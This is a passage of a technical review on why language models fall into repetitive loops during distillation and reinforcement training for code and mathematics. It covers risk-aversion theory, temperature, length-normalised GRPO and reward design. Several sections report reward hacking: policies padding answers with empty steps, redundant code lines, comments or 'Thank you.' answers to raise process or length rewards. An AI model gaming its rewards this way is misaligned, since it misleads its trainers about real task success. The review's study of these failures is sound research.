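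Liu and colleagues' figures show mixed effects of instruction tuning on repetition, although they conclude that it generally reduces it. Instruction tuning cut the share of repeated lines in the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama from 35.7 to 16.8 percent. It raised the share in all three sizes of DeepSeekCoder, tripling it in the largest from 7.8 to 23.6 percent. Instruction-tuned code models can therefore start reinforcement training with very different levels of repetition.

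Dong and colleagues offer a more direct look at what training on code does. CodeLlama is Llama 2 with further training on code, so comparing the two holds much else constant. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and rise with the share of statements that repeat a grammatical pattern within one output, under greedy decoding:

| Prompts | Llama 2 | CodeLlama | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code with its last pattern pasted in 5 to 10 more times | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
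| Repetitive code from two benchmarks | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Partial code from real repositories | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

CodeLlama scores higher than Llama 2 on every set. The last two rows are biased against CodeLlama because their prompts are ones on which it or one of three other models, not including Llama 2, had already produced repetition. The first row, where the gap is widest, does not have this bias. DeepSeek-Coder is also a code model but scores below Llama 2 on two of the three sets, so training on code does not always lead to more structural repetition. Dong and colleagues say the causes of structural repetition are still unclear.

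### When the useful next step is hard to learn

*Distillation* trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pipis and colleagues observed that the student often loops far more than its teacher. The training data alone do not explain this, because a student that had learned the teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop just as rarely. The researchers therefore looked for the cause in errors the student makes while learning, and found two kinds that lead to loops.

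They call the first *risk aversion*. At many points in its reasoning, a model can either take the next useful step or do something easy that leads back to the same point, such as restating the problem. For instance, a model debugging a program might either try one of five possible fixes, only one of which is right, or reread the error message. If it can't tell the fixes apart, it has to spread its probability over all five, while rereading keeps its full share.

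Their Proposition 3.1 makes this exact. Suppose there are n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct "hard" action, and one "easy" action that is available in all of them. In the training data, the correct hard action has probability 1 − p and the easy action has probability p. The learner can't tell the situations apart, so it must use the same probabilities in all of them: q₀ for the easy action and q₁ to qₙ for the hard ones. Its average loss is

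ℓ = −p · log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) · (log q₁ + … + log qₙ)

The probabilities must add up to 1. Minimising the loss under that condition requires p/q₀ and (1 − p)/(n·qᵢ) to equal the same constant, and adding everything up shows that the constant is 1. So the best such a learner can do is

q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n for each hard action

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, each hard action gets 0.7/5 = 0.14 and the easy one keeps 0.3. The correct step occurs 70 percent of the time in the training data, but under greedy decoding this learner always picks the easy action, returns to the same point, and picks it again. Three indistinguishable options are enough to cause this, because 0.7/3 is about 0.23, which is less than 0.3.

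To see whether real networks behave like this, Pipis and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on an artificial puzzle. The model gets a list of connections, a start point and a goal, and has to write out a walk from one to the other:

```
start → root → a1 → a2 → a3 → a4
             → b1 → b2 → b3 → b4
             → c1 → c2 → c3 → c4
             → d1 → d2 → d3 → d4   (goal)
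             → e1 → e2 → e3 → e4
```

Every puzzle uses new random labels, so the model cannot memorise the answer. The only hard step is at the root, where the model must work out which of five branches leads to the goal. In the training walks, each move goes towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3. A model that learned these probabilities perfectly would therefore walk straight to the goal under greedy decoding.

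The 85-million-parameter model they trained mostly went back and forth between the start and the root. It reached the goal in 5.5 percent of puzzles, compared with 20 percent for picking a branch at random. When they shortened each branch from four steps to two, the choice at the root became learnable, the greedy loops disappeared and accuracy was nearly perfect. These and the other puzzle results below come from the corrected version of the paper. Pipis and colleagues retrained the models after learning of an error in how their code handled padding, the filler tokens that bring training examples to equal length. The main conclusions did not change.

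Smaller networks looped even on the short branches. In a version with more possible labels, a twelve-layer network never jumped back from the root to the start under greedy decoding, while a two-layer network did so about 10 times per puzzle and a one-layer network about 53 times. The proposition explains only part of this. Under it, the easy action keeps its probability of 0.3, but the one-layer network gave that action 0.53 on average, counting each puzzle equally. Small networks seem to overestimate the probability of the easy action as well as spread their probability over the hard ones.

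### When small errors persist

The second kind of error can cause loops even when nothing is hard to learn. Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks so that each followed a randomly chosen branch of the five to its end and returned to the start if the goal was not there. The ideal model gives each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were off by only around 0.05, but the errors tended to favour the same branches each time it returned to the start. Under greedy decoding, it visited the most-visited branch in each puzzle nearly 12 times on average and reached the goal in only 44 percent of puzzles.

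The errors must be partly built into what the model learned. Ordinary self-reinforcement, in which the model repeats a branch because it can see that it took that branch before, does not fully explain them. On consecutive visits to the root, the top-ranked branch was the same 80 percent of the time and the second-ranked branch 60 percent of the time, even though greedy decoding never chose the second-ranked one.

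A small change to the training walks removed these loops. On each return to the root, Pipis and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the probability of every branch already visited and divided the amount removed equally among the rest. After one failed visit, that branch has probability 0.1 and each of the others 0.225, so an error of 0.05 can no longer make the visited branch the most likely. The retrained model solved every puzzle without visiting a branch twice.

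The two kinds of error can also combine. In a version with ten branches, the training walks took the correct branch half the time and divided the other half equally among four wrong ones. After trying one of these wrong branches and coming back, the model can recognise that branch, which has probability 0.125 in the training data. It still can't tell the other nine apart, so each gets (1 − 0.125)/9, or about 0.097, and the branch that just failed becomes the most likely choice. Greedy accuracy was 15 percent. The same effect could contribute to repeated submissions when models write code, but the experiment did not test that.

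A tiny amount of looping text in a training corpus might be enough to make real language models reinforce their own loops. In the risk-aversion puzzle, the probability of jumping back to the start did not grow as the model looped. When Pipis and colleagues replaced one training walk in a thousand with an endless loop between the start and the root, the probability rose towards 1 as a loop went on. At temperature 0.2, this change to the training data raised the average number of jumps back from the root from 6 to 34.

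### How often real models loop

The same study measured looping in finished reasoning models on competition mathematics, with the 30-gram rule from the previous section. At temperature 0 the results were:

| Model | Responses that loop |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B / 7B / 32B | 76% / 49% / 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B / 7B | 30% / 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% |

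Within each model family, larger models loop less. Ordinary instruction-tuned models from the Qwen and Phi-4 families looped very little. One likely reason reasoning models loop more is that they learn from text full of restatements and fresh starts, which gives them more easy ways to return to an earlier point.

Pipis and colleagues cut off one response by a student model, the smallest OpenThinker3, just before its final loop and had both the student and its teacher continue from there. They sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7, and a GPT-5 grader found a useful new idea in only 1 of the student's and 34 of the teacher's, which is consistent with risk aversion. However, when the teacher continued a different response from a late point under greedy decoding, it fell into the same loop as the student. That text already contained several rounds of the student's confused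 reasoning, so the preceding text can make a model loop even if it rarely does so on its own.

Other studies disagree about whether larger models loop less. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) also finds fewer reasoning loops in larger models, in failed attempts at competition problems. Duan and colleagues find no significant relation between looping and either size or distillation on LoopBench, their set of 700 arithmetic and logic problems designed to provoke loops. In their data, however, the distilled Qwen models loop less as they get bigger, from 62 percent of responses at 7B to 50 percent at 32B. The three Qwen3 models they tested loop in about 30 percent of responses regardless of size. Whether larger models loop less may well depend on how the model family was trained.

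They also found that all types of model fell into loops of digits during long calculations, while loops of whole sentences were rare outside reasoning models. A code model that reasons before writing can fall into either kind of loop.

### Why a higher temperature does not remove the cause

Raising the temperature makes it more likely that a model will leave a loop, but it leaves the learned probabilities as they are. The example with p = 0.3 and n = 5 shows the difference:

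| Temperature | Learner repeats the easy action | Learner takes the correct step | Perfect learner takes the correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.70 |

At temperature 1, the learner no longer stays in the loop for long, but it still picks the correct step only 14 percent of the time. No temperature can raise that above one in six, because at best all six options become equally likely.

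Pipis and colleagues found the same thing in their puzzles. They trained a model on walks that sometimes explored wrong branches, so that it could learn to try other branches. At temperature 1 it reached the goal in 72 percent of puzzles, but its walks were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. But in the puzzle with small persistent errors, moderate randomness raised accuracy to about 99 percent, and the walks were as short as the ideal ones. How much temperature helps therefore depends on how large the underlying errors are.

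In code, there is evidence that raising the sampling temperature helps outputs end on their own but makes correct solutions less common. Dong and colleagues ran CodeLlama on repository prompts that tend to cause repetition. Under greedy decoding, none of the outputs ended before the limit of 4,096 tokens, while 5 percent did at temperature 0.2 and 77 percent at 0.8. But the share of programs that compiled rose only from 30 to 37 percent. On HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 lowered the share of correct solutions from 30 to 23 percent.

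Some loops also persist at fairly high temperatures. Lazaridis and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and one Gemma 4 model still looped in 7 of 8 attempts to list the 88 constellations. In one attempt, the first 47 entries were mostly right and the remaining 41 were all "Volans". It looks as though repeating an entry was easier for the model than producing the next correct one, although the study did not test that explanation.

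*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025), which deals with models that interpret existing code, instead names greedy decoding as the root cause. Greedy decoding does make it harder to leave a loop, but it can't be the whole cause, because a perfect learner using it can solve the puzzles of Pipis and colleagues without looping.

### One model before and after reinforcement training

*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) allows a rare direct comparison of a model before and after reinforcement training. Phi-4-reasoning learned by imitating reasoning generated by OpenAI's o3-mini. Phi-4-reasoning-plus is the same 14-billion-parameter model after a short phase of reinforcement training on about 6,000 mathematics problems, which improved its accuracy in mathematics and made its outputs about 1.5 times as long on average.

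Reinforcement training left looping about the same in the Phi-4 family. Pipis and colleagues measured looping rates of 43 percent before it and 45 percent after, on competition mathematics at temperature 0. Duan and colleagues found 41.2 and 41.9 percent on LoopBench. The original Phi-4, which had not yet been trained to imitate reasoning examples, barely looped in the tests by Pipis and colleagues, so most of the looping in this family came from the imitation stage.

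A moderate change in either direction could have gone unnoticed between the 43 and 45 percent figures. The test used 60 problems with 20 responses each, but at temperature 0 the responses to one problem are nearly the same. Counting only the problems gives each figure a margin of error of about 13 points. LoopBench has far more problems, so a large change there is unlikely.

Unlike the other models Pipis and colleagues tested, Phi-4 loops more on easy problems than on hard ones. It often finds the answer and then endlessly repeats that it is about to present it. A reward might affect these loops differently from loops that occur before the model has solved the problem.

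The comparison shows that reinforcement training can raise accuracy and lengthen outputs without much change in looping. It covers one short run on mathematics, so it does not show what a long run on code would do. Pipis and colleagues expect the same learning errors to matter in reinforcement training, because a policy trained on its own successful outputs is in effect learning from a better version of itself. The useful steps in those outputs can still be hard to learn, while any restatements are easy.

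## Rewards that repetition can earn

If loops earn reward during reinforcement training, a model that already loops is likely to keep looping and may learn to loop more. A reward can favour repetition by accident if it depends on the length of the answer, adds up scores for separate steps, or comes from a verifier that ignores most of the text.

### When longer wrong answers lose less

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained models with PPO to solve mathematics problems. With a simple reward of 1 for a correct answer, responses grew until many of them ran past the context window of about 16,000 tokens, and training accuracy fell. Yeo and colleagues designed the *cosine reward* to control response length. It gives every correct answer more than any wrong one, and gives short correct answers more than long ones. Wrong answers lose less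 if they are long, which should encourage the model to think for longer when it is unlikely to be right. An answer that reaches the length limit gets a separate fixed penalty.

The reward moves along a cosine curve from a value r₀ at length zero to a value r_L at the maximum length. The standard curve between two such values is

reward = r_L + ½ · (r₀ − r_L) · (1 + cos(π · length / maximum length))

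Correct and wrong answers each have their own r₀ and r_L. Suppose the maximum length is 16,384 tokens, the reward for correct answers falls from 1 to 0.5, and the reward for wrong answers rises from −1 to −0.5. These values are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Length (tokens) | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.93 | −0.93 |
| 8,192 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 12,288 | 0.57 | −0.57 |

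A wrong answer that grows from 4,096 to 12,288 tokens by repeating itself gains 0.35 in reward, while a correct answer padded the same way loses 0.35. If the policy solves a problem with probability p and padding does not change p, the expected gain from padding is 0.35 · (1 − 2p). This is 0.28 for a problem the policy solves 10 percent of the time, 0.07 at 40 percent, and negative above 50 percent.

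Yeo and colleagues observed this pattern in a Llama-3.1-8B model that had first learned to imitate long reasoning. The cosine reward made length and training accuracy much more stable. With enough training, however, the model lengthened its answers to hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. Both the upward pressure on length and the amount of padding were greater when training accuracy was low. The model also wrote "alternatively," less often, which suggests that it tried new approaches less often. Yeo and colleagues do not report the share of repetitive responses in the main text, so it is unclear how much of the extra length was repetition. A penalty on repeated n-grams, described in a later section, reduced the problem.

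The reward's settings strongly affected response length. When Yeo and colleagues let the reward for correct answers rise with length, responses rapidly became much longer. Responses also became longer when the reward for correct answers was lower relative to the reward for wrong ones. They attribute this to the model needing more confidence in an answer before it is worth stopping to give it.

If the penalty for reaching the length limit outweighs the reward for a long wrong answer, padding of this kind is rewarded only when the model stops before the limit. The clip ratio would therefore not count the loops that earn the most reward.

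In code training with GRPO, a length bonus could have an even stronger effect on problems that the policy never solves. With a pass-or-fail reward, four failing programs all get an advantage of zero. With the length bonus and the values in the table, if three failing answers have 4,096 tokens each and a fourth is padded to 12,288, the padded answer gets an advantage of about 1.73, the same as the single passing median function in the first section. Making the bonus ten times smaller would barely reduce this advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This effect is calculated rather than observed, since Yeo and colleagues trained on mathematics and used PPO, which does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

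### When the scores of many steps add up

A single reward at the end does not show which part of a failed answer was wrong. A *process reward model* is a second model that scores each step of the answer, such as a paragraph of reasoning or a line of code. Training can add these scores to the reward for the final result.

If the scores are mostly positive, the total grows with the number of steps. Five useful steps at 0.9 each add up to 4.5, and adding twenty pointless steps at 0.2 each raises the total to 8.5.

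Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, report an extreme case of empty steps earning reward. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on mathematics with PPO, giving a reward of 5 for a correct answer and up to 1 for each step. One resulting answer received a total return of 146.42. It opens with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which contain no working but score above 0.9. Later steps consist of one emoji or a word such as "nothing", and score between 0.12 and 0.20. At those scores, 25 to 42 empty steps earn as much as a correct answer.

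The model solved 24.9 percent of problems on the MATH benchmark before training and 30.6 percent after training on correctness alone. With process rewards added, it solved 11.2 percent after the first pass through the data and even fewer after later passes.

Gao and colleagues tracked answer length and the number of steps during training, and both rose sharply. They did not track repetition, but they altered correct solutions to test whether repetition raises the reward. They repeated a middle step in some solutions and added nonsense steps to the end of others. The padded solutions ranked far above the originals by summed process reward.

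They propose two ways to remove the incentive. The first, *Clip*, subtracts a threshold η from each score r and caps the result at zero, giving min(r − η, 0). Since no step can then earn more than zero, an extra step can't raise the total. The second, *Delta*, replaces each score with the difference between it and the next one. The final step gets no process score, because the reward for correctness already covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score. For three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, followed by a final step, the total is

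(0.9 − 0.6) + (0.6 − 0.8) + 0.8 = 0.9

All the scores except the first cancel, however many steps there are. With Clip and Delta together, the model solved 31.4 percent of problems, less than one point more than with the correctness reward alone. The two fixes prevented the damage, but the process rewards added little for this model.

Gao and colleagues also tried two simpler remedies, adjusting scores for solution length and applying a fixed penalty per step, but neither fully worked. Under both, repeating the last sentence of a correct solution often enough produced a version that ranked above the original.

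### Lines of code that are never wrong

The same problem arises in code when a process reward model scores every line. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, built such a model and used it in PPO training. To label a line, they had the policy complete the program from that point, up to 20 times. The label was +1 if any completion passed all the tests, and −1 otherwise.

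These labels show only whether the program can still succeed, so a line can get +1 without contributing anything. In the `count_vowels` loop from earlier sections, the policy could still finish the program correctly after each extra `total = 0`, so every copy would tend to get +1.

Dai and colleagues noticed that a policy could raise its total reward by writing excess lines, so they divided each score by the number of lines in the response, which turned the total into an average. The policy could still exploit the average by adding comments, which are easier to write than correct code, so they changed the label for comments to 0.

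An invented failing program shows what each fix does. It has ten lines, of which the first four score +1 and the other six, from the first error onward, score −1. Now suppose that the policy inserts ten harmless lines before the error:

| Inserted lines | Sum of scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −0.2 |
| 10 comments that score +1 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 10 comments that score 0 | −2 | −0.1 |
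| 10 redundant statements that score +1 | 8 | 0.4 |

The zero label removes most of the gain from comments. Failing programs still gain a little, because the comments pull their negative average toward zero. The label doesn't affect redundant statements, which earn as much as the comments did originally.

The weights in the reward limit how much padding can raise it. Dai and colleagues multiplied the process reward by 0.25 for failing programs and by 0.025 for passing ones, which also received 1 for passing all the tests. A failing program can therefore never receive more than a passing one, however much padding it contains. But padding can still change which failing program gets the highest reward.

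With these safeguards, process rewards helped slightly. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the solve rate rose from 27.5 to 28.5 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 28.2 to 28.9 percent for Doubao-Lite, an in-house ByteDance model. Dai and colleagues say they observed the policy exploiting the process rewards with redundant code, but they do not report how often this happened or count the excess lines or comments.

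Another safeguard is to give process rewards only when the program passes its tests. In *ReCode* (2025), rewarding the reasoning behind failing programs made code generation worse, apparently because the policy exploited unreliable scores. This result concerns task performance, not repetition. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, similarly advises using process rewards only as an aid to learning and keeping them consistent with the final test results.

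### The minimum instead of the sum

Cheng and colleagues blame the summing itself. In the usual *sum-form* credit assignment, the return at a step adds up the scores of that step and all later ones. Their method, PURE, uses a *min-form* instead, in which an answer is only as good as its worst step. If the worst step is number w, the return at step t is

Gₜ = the lowest score from step t onward, if t ≤ w
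Gₜ = 0, if t > w

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with an answer from their mathematics training. It has three steps on how to approach the problem and six on solving it. The sum-form returns below use a discount factor of 1, and both columns leave out the baseline.

| Step | Content | Score | Sum-form return | Min-form return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
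| 2 | Thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 | Thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | Solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | Solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | Solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | Solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | Solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | Solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

In the sum-form, all the thinking steps have positive returns and all the solving steps have negative ones. Even steps 4 and 6, which have good scores, get negative returns because errors follow them. An update based on these returns makes thinking more likely and solving less likely. In the min-form, no step of this wrong answer has a positive return.

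Programmers can add the min-form to existing training code without changing how it calculates returns. They multiply each score by a weight and then sum as usual:

weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ/T) / (exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−rₙ/T))

T is a small constant, 0.1 in the main runs. Low scores get by far the largest weights, so the sum comes close to the minimum. For the answer above, the return at the first step is −0.66 instead of −0.70.

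On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sum-form training collapsed at step 25, both with process rewards alone and with a verifier's reward added for a tenth of the problems. By step 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30 percent, compared with 39.5 percent for the base model. The min-form runs stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached averages of 49.3 and 53.3 percent.

The sum-form collapse started with what Cheng and colleagues call "only thinking, not solving", rather than with loops. In their example, the model divides a trigonometry problem into seven steps and describes a useful identity or simplification in each, but never substitutes the numbers. A repetition score would probably not flag this answer, since the content of each step is different. The behaviour that the sum-form encourages seems to depend on which steps the process reward model scores too highly.

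Under the min-form, an extra harmless step neither raises nor lowers the reward because it leaves the lowest score unchanged. The min-form therefore removes an incentive to repeat but does not discourage repetition.

The min-form also allowed the opposite problem, very short or empty answers. When Cheng and colleagues trained with process rewards alone, the verifier's reward, which they only logged, dropped sharply at step 270 while the process reward rose. The policy had learned to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The process reward model gave these answers high scores because it scores each step without information about whether more steps follow. Adding the verifier's reward for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable.

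### Looping answers that the verifier accepts

That combination of rewards did not always prevent loops. Cheng and colleagues used it again to train Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, on mathematics, but doubled the process rewards. In this run, also described in the section on measurement, highly repetitive answers first counted as correct at step 361, and training collapsed at step 365. With one update per step, the collapse took at most five updates. Both correct and incorrect answers kept getting longer and more repetitive until about step 380.

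Cheng and colleagues conclude that repetition in answers accepted as correct caused the collapse, since repetition in incorrect answers had done no visible harm. They suggest that a process reward model could in principle detect such answers, but the training data for theirs contained no similar examples.

Changing the reward for highly repetitive correct answers from 1 to 0 did not prevent the collapse. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to reworded repetition, which still earned the full reward because the repetition score does not detect it.

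The change may have done so little for other reasons. It seems to have affected only the verifier's reward, so looping answers may still have earned process rewards, which were twice their usual size. If this run used the same data as the others, nine tenths of the problems had no verifier's reward to withhold. Any wrong answer also gets a 0 from the verifier, so that reward doesn't favor an ordinary wrong answer over a looping one. The timing supports Cheng and colleagues' account, but a single run can't rule out that loops spread partly for reasons unrelated to the verifier.

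### What tests of code leave out

Code verifiers could accept looping answers too, because the tests run only on the program. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Software extracts the code from the response, which can remove explanations, reasoning and formatting marks, and then runs the tests on that code.

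Suppose a response contains a correct median function and then repeats "This also handles an empty list." until it reaches the length limit. If the grading software extracts the function, the tests pass and the response earns full reward. GRPO would then give the repeated sentences the same positive advantage as the code.

A loop inside the program can pass as well:

```python
def is_even(n): return n % 2 == 0
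def is_even(n): return n % 2 == 0
def is_even(n): return n % 2 == 0
```

Python uses the last definition, so this program passes any test that a single copy would pass, as long as it ends before the length limit cuts it off. A loop in the reasoning before the program must also end in time, or there will be no program to test. Of the loops that run to the limit, those that come after the finished program are therefore the most likely to earn a reward.

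The claim that looping text can earn a reward in code training is inferred from how these verifiers work. None of the code studies discussed so far reports how many passing responses contain loops, or shows a collapse that began with them.

There is better evidence that code training can change program features that the tests do not check. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained separate policies on competition problems with tests of varying strictness. The loosest reward used only tests with inputs shorter than about 100 characters, while the strictest used every test. They evaluated all the policies on the full set of tests. On hard problems, policies trained with stricter rewards wrote fewer programs that ran out of time or memory but more that gave wrong answers or crashed, so the overall solve rate hardly changed.

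Repetitive loops are only partly comparable to slow brute-force programs. A brute-force program is often easier to write than a fast one, so training with loose tests tends to favor it. Repeating a sentence after a finished program does not make the program more likely to pass, so training could reinforce such loops only if they first appeared in passing responses for some other reason, as may have happened at step 361 of the mathematics run.

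### Collapse in a comparison of code rewards

Ouyang and colleagues trained four code models with GRPO on hard Python problems and compared five rewards. Two of these would give full marks to many repetitive programs. The *format* reward requires only that the software can extract some code, and the *syntax* reward requires that the code parses. A function with 30 copies of `total = 0` satisfies both. But the syntax reward did no clear harm to the two models that write from left to right. One of them, Qwen2.5-Coder, solved 88.4 percent of the HumanEval exercises before this training and 89.6 percent after it. This suggests that a reward that repetitive code can satisfy does not necessarily cause repetition, at least within the 719 steps of these runs.

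The study does report collapses, but in *diffusion* models. A diffusion model starts with a block of masked tokens and fills it in over many rounds. One such model, DiffuCoder, was very sensitive to the choice of reward:

| Reward used to train DiffuCoder | HumanEval exercises solved |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 65.2% |
| Static checking, which looks for likely defects without running the code | 67.7% |
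| Share of tests passed | 59.1% |
| Syntax | 49.4% |
| Format and share of tests passed, added together | 47.6% |
| Format, syntax, static checking and share of tests passed, introduced in stages | 64.6% |

Ouyang and colleagues identify the failures from benchmark scores and from rewards that stopped varying between samples. They do not measure repetition, and they leave closer analysis of the generated text to future work. Ten samples that earn the same reward for a prompt could be copies of one program or different programs that fail in different ways. These models also wrote at most 256 tokens, which leaves little room for long loops like those in the mathematics run. The collapses therefore show that a poor combination of rewards can damage a code model, but not that it causes repetition.

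## How the policy update lets repetition spread

Repetition can spread even when it never earns a higher reward. The reward determines whether an output's advantage is positive or negative, but how much that advantage changes each token's probability depends on the update rule. Two runs with the same reward can therefore have very different effects on the same loop. Much of the evidence comes from mathematics training, but two projects that trained models to write GPU kernels provide some evidence from code.

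### Division by response length

GRPO adjusts the policy to increase this quantity:

J = (1/G) · Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) · Σₜ min(ρᵢₜ·Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ)

G is the number of outputs for the prompt, |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in output i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the new probability of token t divided by its old probability. The min and clip terms keep this ratio from moving far outside the band described in the first section. Some versions also subtract a KL penalty.

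At the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1, and each token's gradient is weighted by Aᵢ/(G·|oᵢ|). Outputs with the same advantage get the same total weight, so each token in a longer output gets a smaller share.

Suppose two of four programs pass and two fail, which gives advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. One failing program has 200 tokens, and the other falls into a loop and runs to 16,000. Leaving out the factor 1/G, which is the same for both, each token of the short program is weighted by −1/200 = −0.005, and each token of the long one by −1/16,000 = −0.0000625. The update therefore penalizes each token of the looping program 80 times less than each token of the short one.

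The number of repeated tokens mostly doesn't make up for the weakened update to each one, because the update changes a token's underlying score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. Once a loop is well established, p may be 0.999, so the update barely changes the score. The tokens that matter are the few at the start of the loop, where the policy could still have done something else, and each of those gets the weakened update.

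Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Dividing by length favours short answers among correct ones and long answers among wrong ones. The policy learns roughly as if its reward were the advantage divided by the length. The cosine reward in the previous section deliberately penalised long wrong answers less, but GRPO does the same even with a plain pass-or-fail reward.

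The incentive shrinks quickly as answers get longer. By this measure, lengthening a wrong answer from 200 to 400 tokens reduces its penalty by 0.0025, while lengthening it from 8,000 to 16,000 reduces the penalty by only 0.00006. The bias therefore encourages padding short wrong answers more than looping for thousands of tokens. The main problem with long loops is that the update does little to stop them.

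Switching to PPO does not necessarily help. The usual PPO formula does not include this division, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found it in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, including Open-Reasoner-Zero's.

### Averaging over all tokens or dividing by a constant

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, divide by the total number of tokens in the group instead. Liu, Chen and colleagues divide by a constant, such as the length limit, and call the result Dr. GRPO. The table shows the push per token in millionths for the group above, if the two passing programs have 400 tokens each and the constant is 16,384:

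| Output | Tokens | GRPO | Average over all tokens | Constant divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 400 | 625 | 59 | 15 |
| Passes | 400 | 625 | 59 | 15 |
| Fails | 200 | −1,250 | −59 | −15 |
| Fails in a loop | 16,000 | −16 | −59 | −15 |

Only comparisons within a column matter, since the learning rate sets the overall scale. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by the standard deviation, which would halve the values in the last column.

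Both alternatives, averaging over all tokens in the group and dividing by a constant, push every token equally hard, but only averaging lets a loop in one program weaken the push on the others. If the looping program had stopped at 200 tokens, the group would have 1,200 tokens instead of 17,000, and averaging would give each token a push of 833 instead of 59. The loop thus reduces the push on the passing programs by a factor of 14.

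Both also remove a protection that GRPO provides by accident. If one of the passing programs were followed by a sentence repeated for 16,000 tokens, GRPO would give each token a fortieth of the weight it would have in a 400-token output. The two alternatives would not make this reduction, and would reinforce every copy of the sentence as strongly as the code. They therefore work better against loops in failing outputs than against loops in outputs that the verifier accepts.

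Yu and colleagues chose their divisor partly because of repetition. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics, overlong outputs often contained "gibberish and repetitive words", and they argued that GRPO's averaging penalised these too weakly. Entropy and response length also rose in an unhealthy way under it. The new divisor made length grow more steadily but raised the score on the 2024 AIME only from 41 to 42 percent. They don't report how many outputs were repetitive before and after the change.

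Liu, Chen and colleagues also studied mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but measured response length rather than repetition. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Length levelled off under Dr. GRPO, and wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter than under GRPO.

Other studies differ on how much the division matters. *R²PO* (2026) compared an early GRPO checkpoint with a later one on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. The average wrong answer grew from 281 to 295 tokens, a small change in the predicted direction, while the average correct answer stayed at 212. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect in GRPO as "not very significant", because correct and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update and pull in opposite directions. It reports a stronger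 effect in GSPO, a variant that applies the clipping band to whole outputs.

Weighting every token equally does not guarantee stable length either. *Ring-Zero* (2026) trained a trillion-parameter reasoning model with a token-level loss, and responses kept growing even on simple questions that the model already answered correctly on the first attempt. The paper attributes this growth to the loss giving long outputs more credit. That explanation is open to doubt, because the derivation in Liu, Chen and colleagues implies that when the loss is divided by a constant, extra length gains nothing on average unless it improves the reward.

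The better averaging method also seems to depend on the starting model. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a comparison of common training techniques in mathematics, found that token-level averaging improved accuracy for Qwen3-8B-Base, but GRPO's original averaging usually did better for the version of Qwen3-8B with further training. Code projects often start from models that have had such training.

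### How the Kevin run broke down

The most detailed account of such a breakdown in code training comes from Baronio and colleagues, who trained QwQ-32B to write GPU kernels. They initially divided each response's loss by its length, as GRPO does. Each multi-turn training step covered 8 tasks, with 16 attempts per task and 4 turns per attempt, for a total of 512 outputs. They updated the model twice on each such batch.

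Odd opening words became more common from about step 48, some 15 steps before the junk appeared. The junk appeared first in the last turn of an attempt, then spread to earlier turns, and the model collapsed. Baronio and colleagues do not explain why it started in the last turn. One possible reason is that the last turn has the longest prompt, full of earlier kernels and error messages, and so differs most from the text QwQ-32B had learned from.

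*Kevin-32B*, an earlier blog post on the project (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025), reports that the junk began at steps 35 to 40 across several runs. With 64 attempts sampled per task instead of 16, it began sooner, around step 30. More attempts give a less noisy estimate of each advantage, so this result counts against noisy advantages as the main cause.

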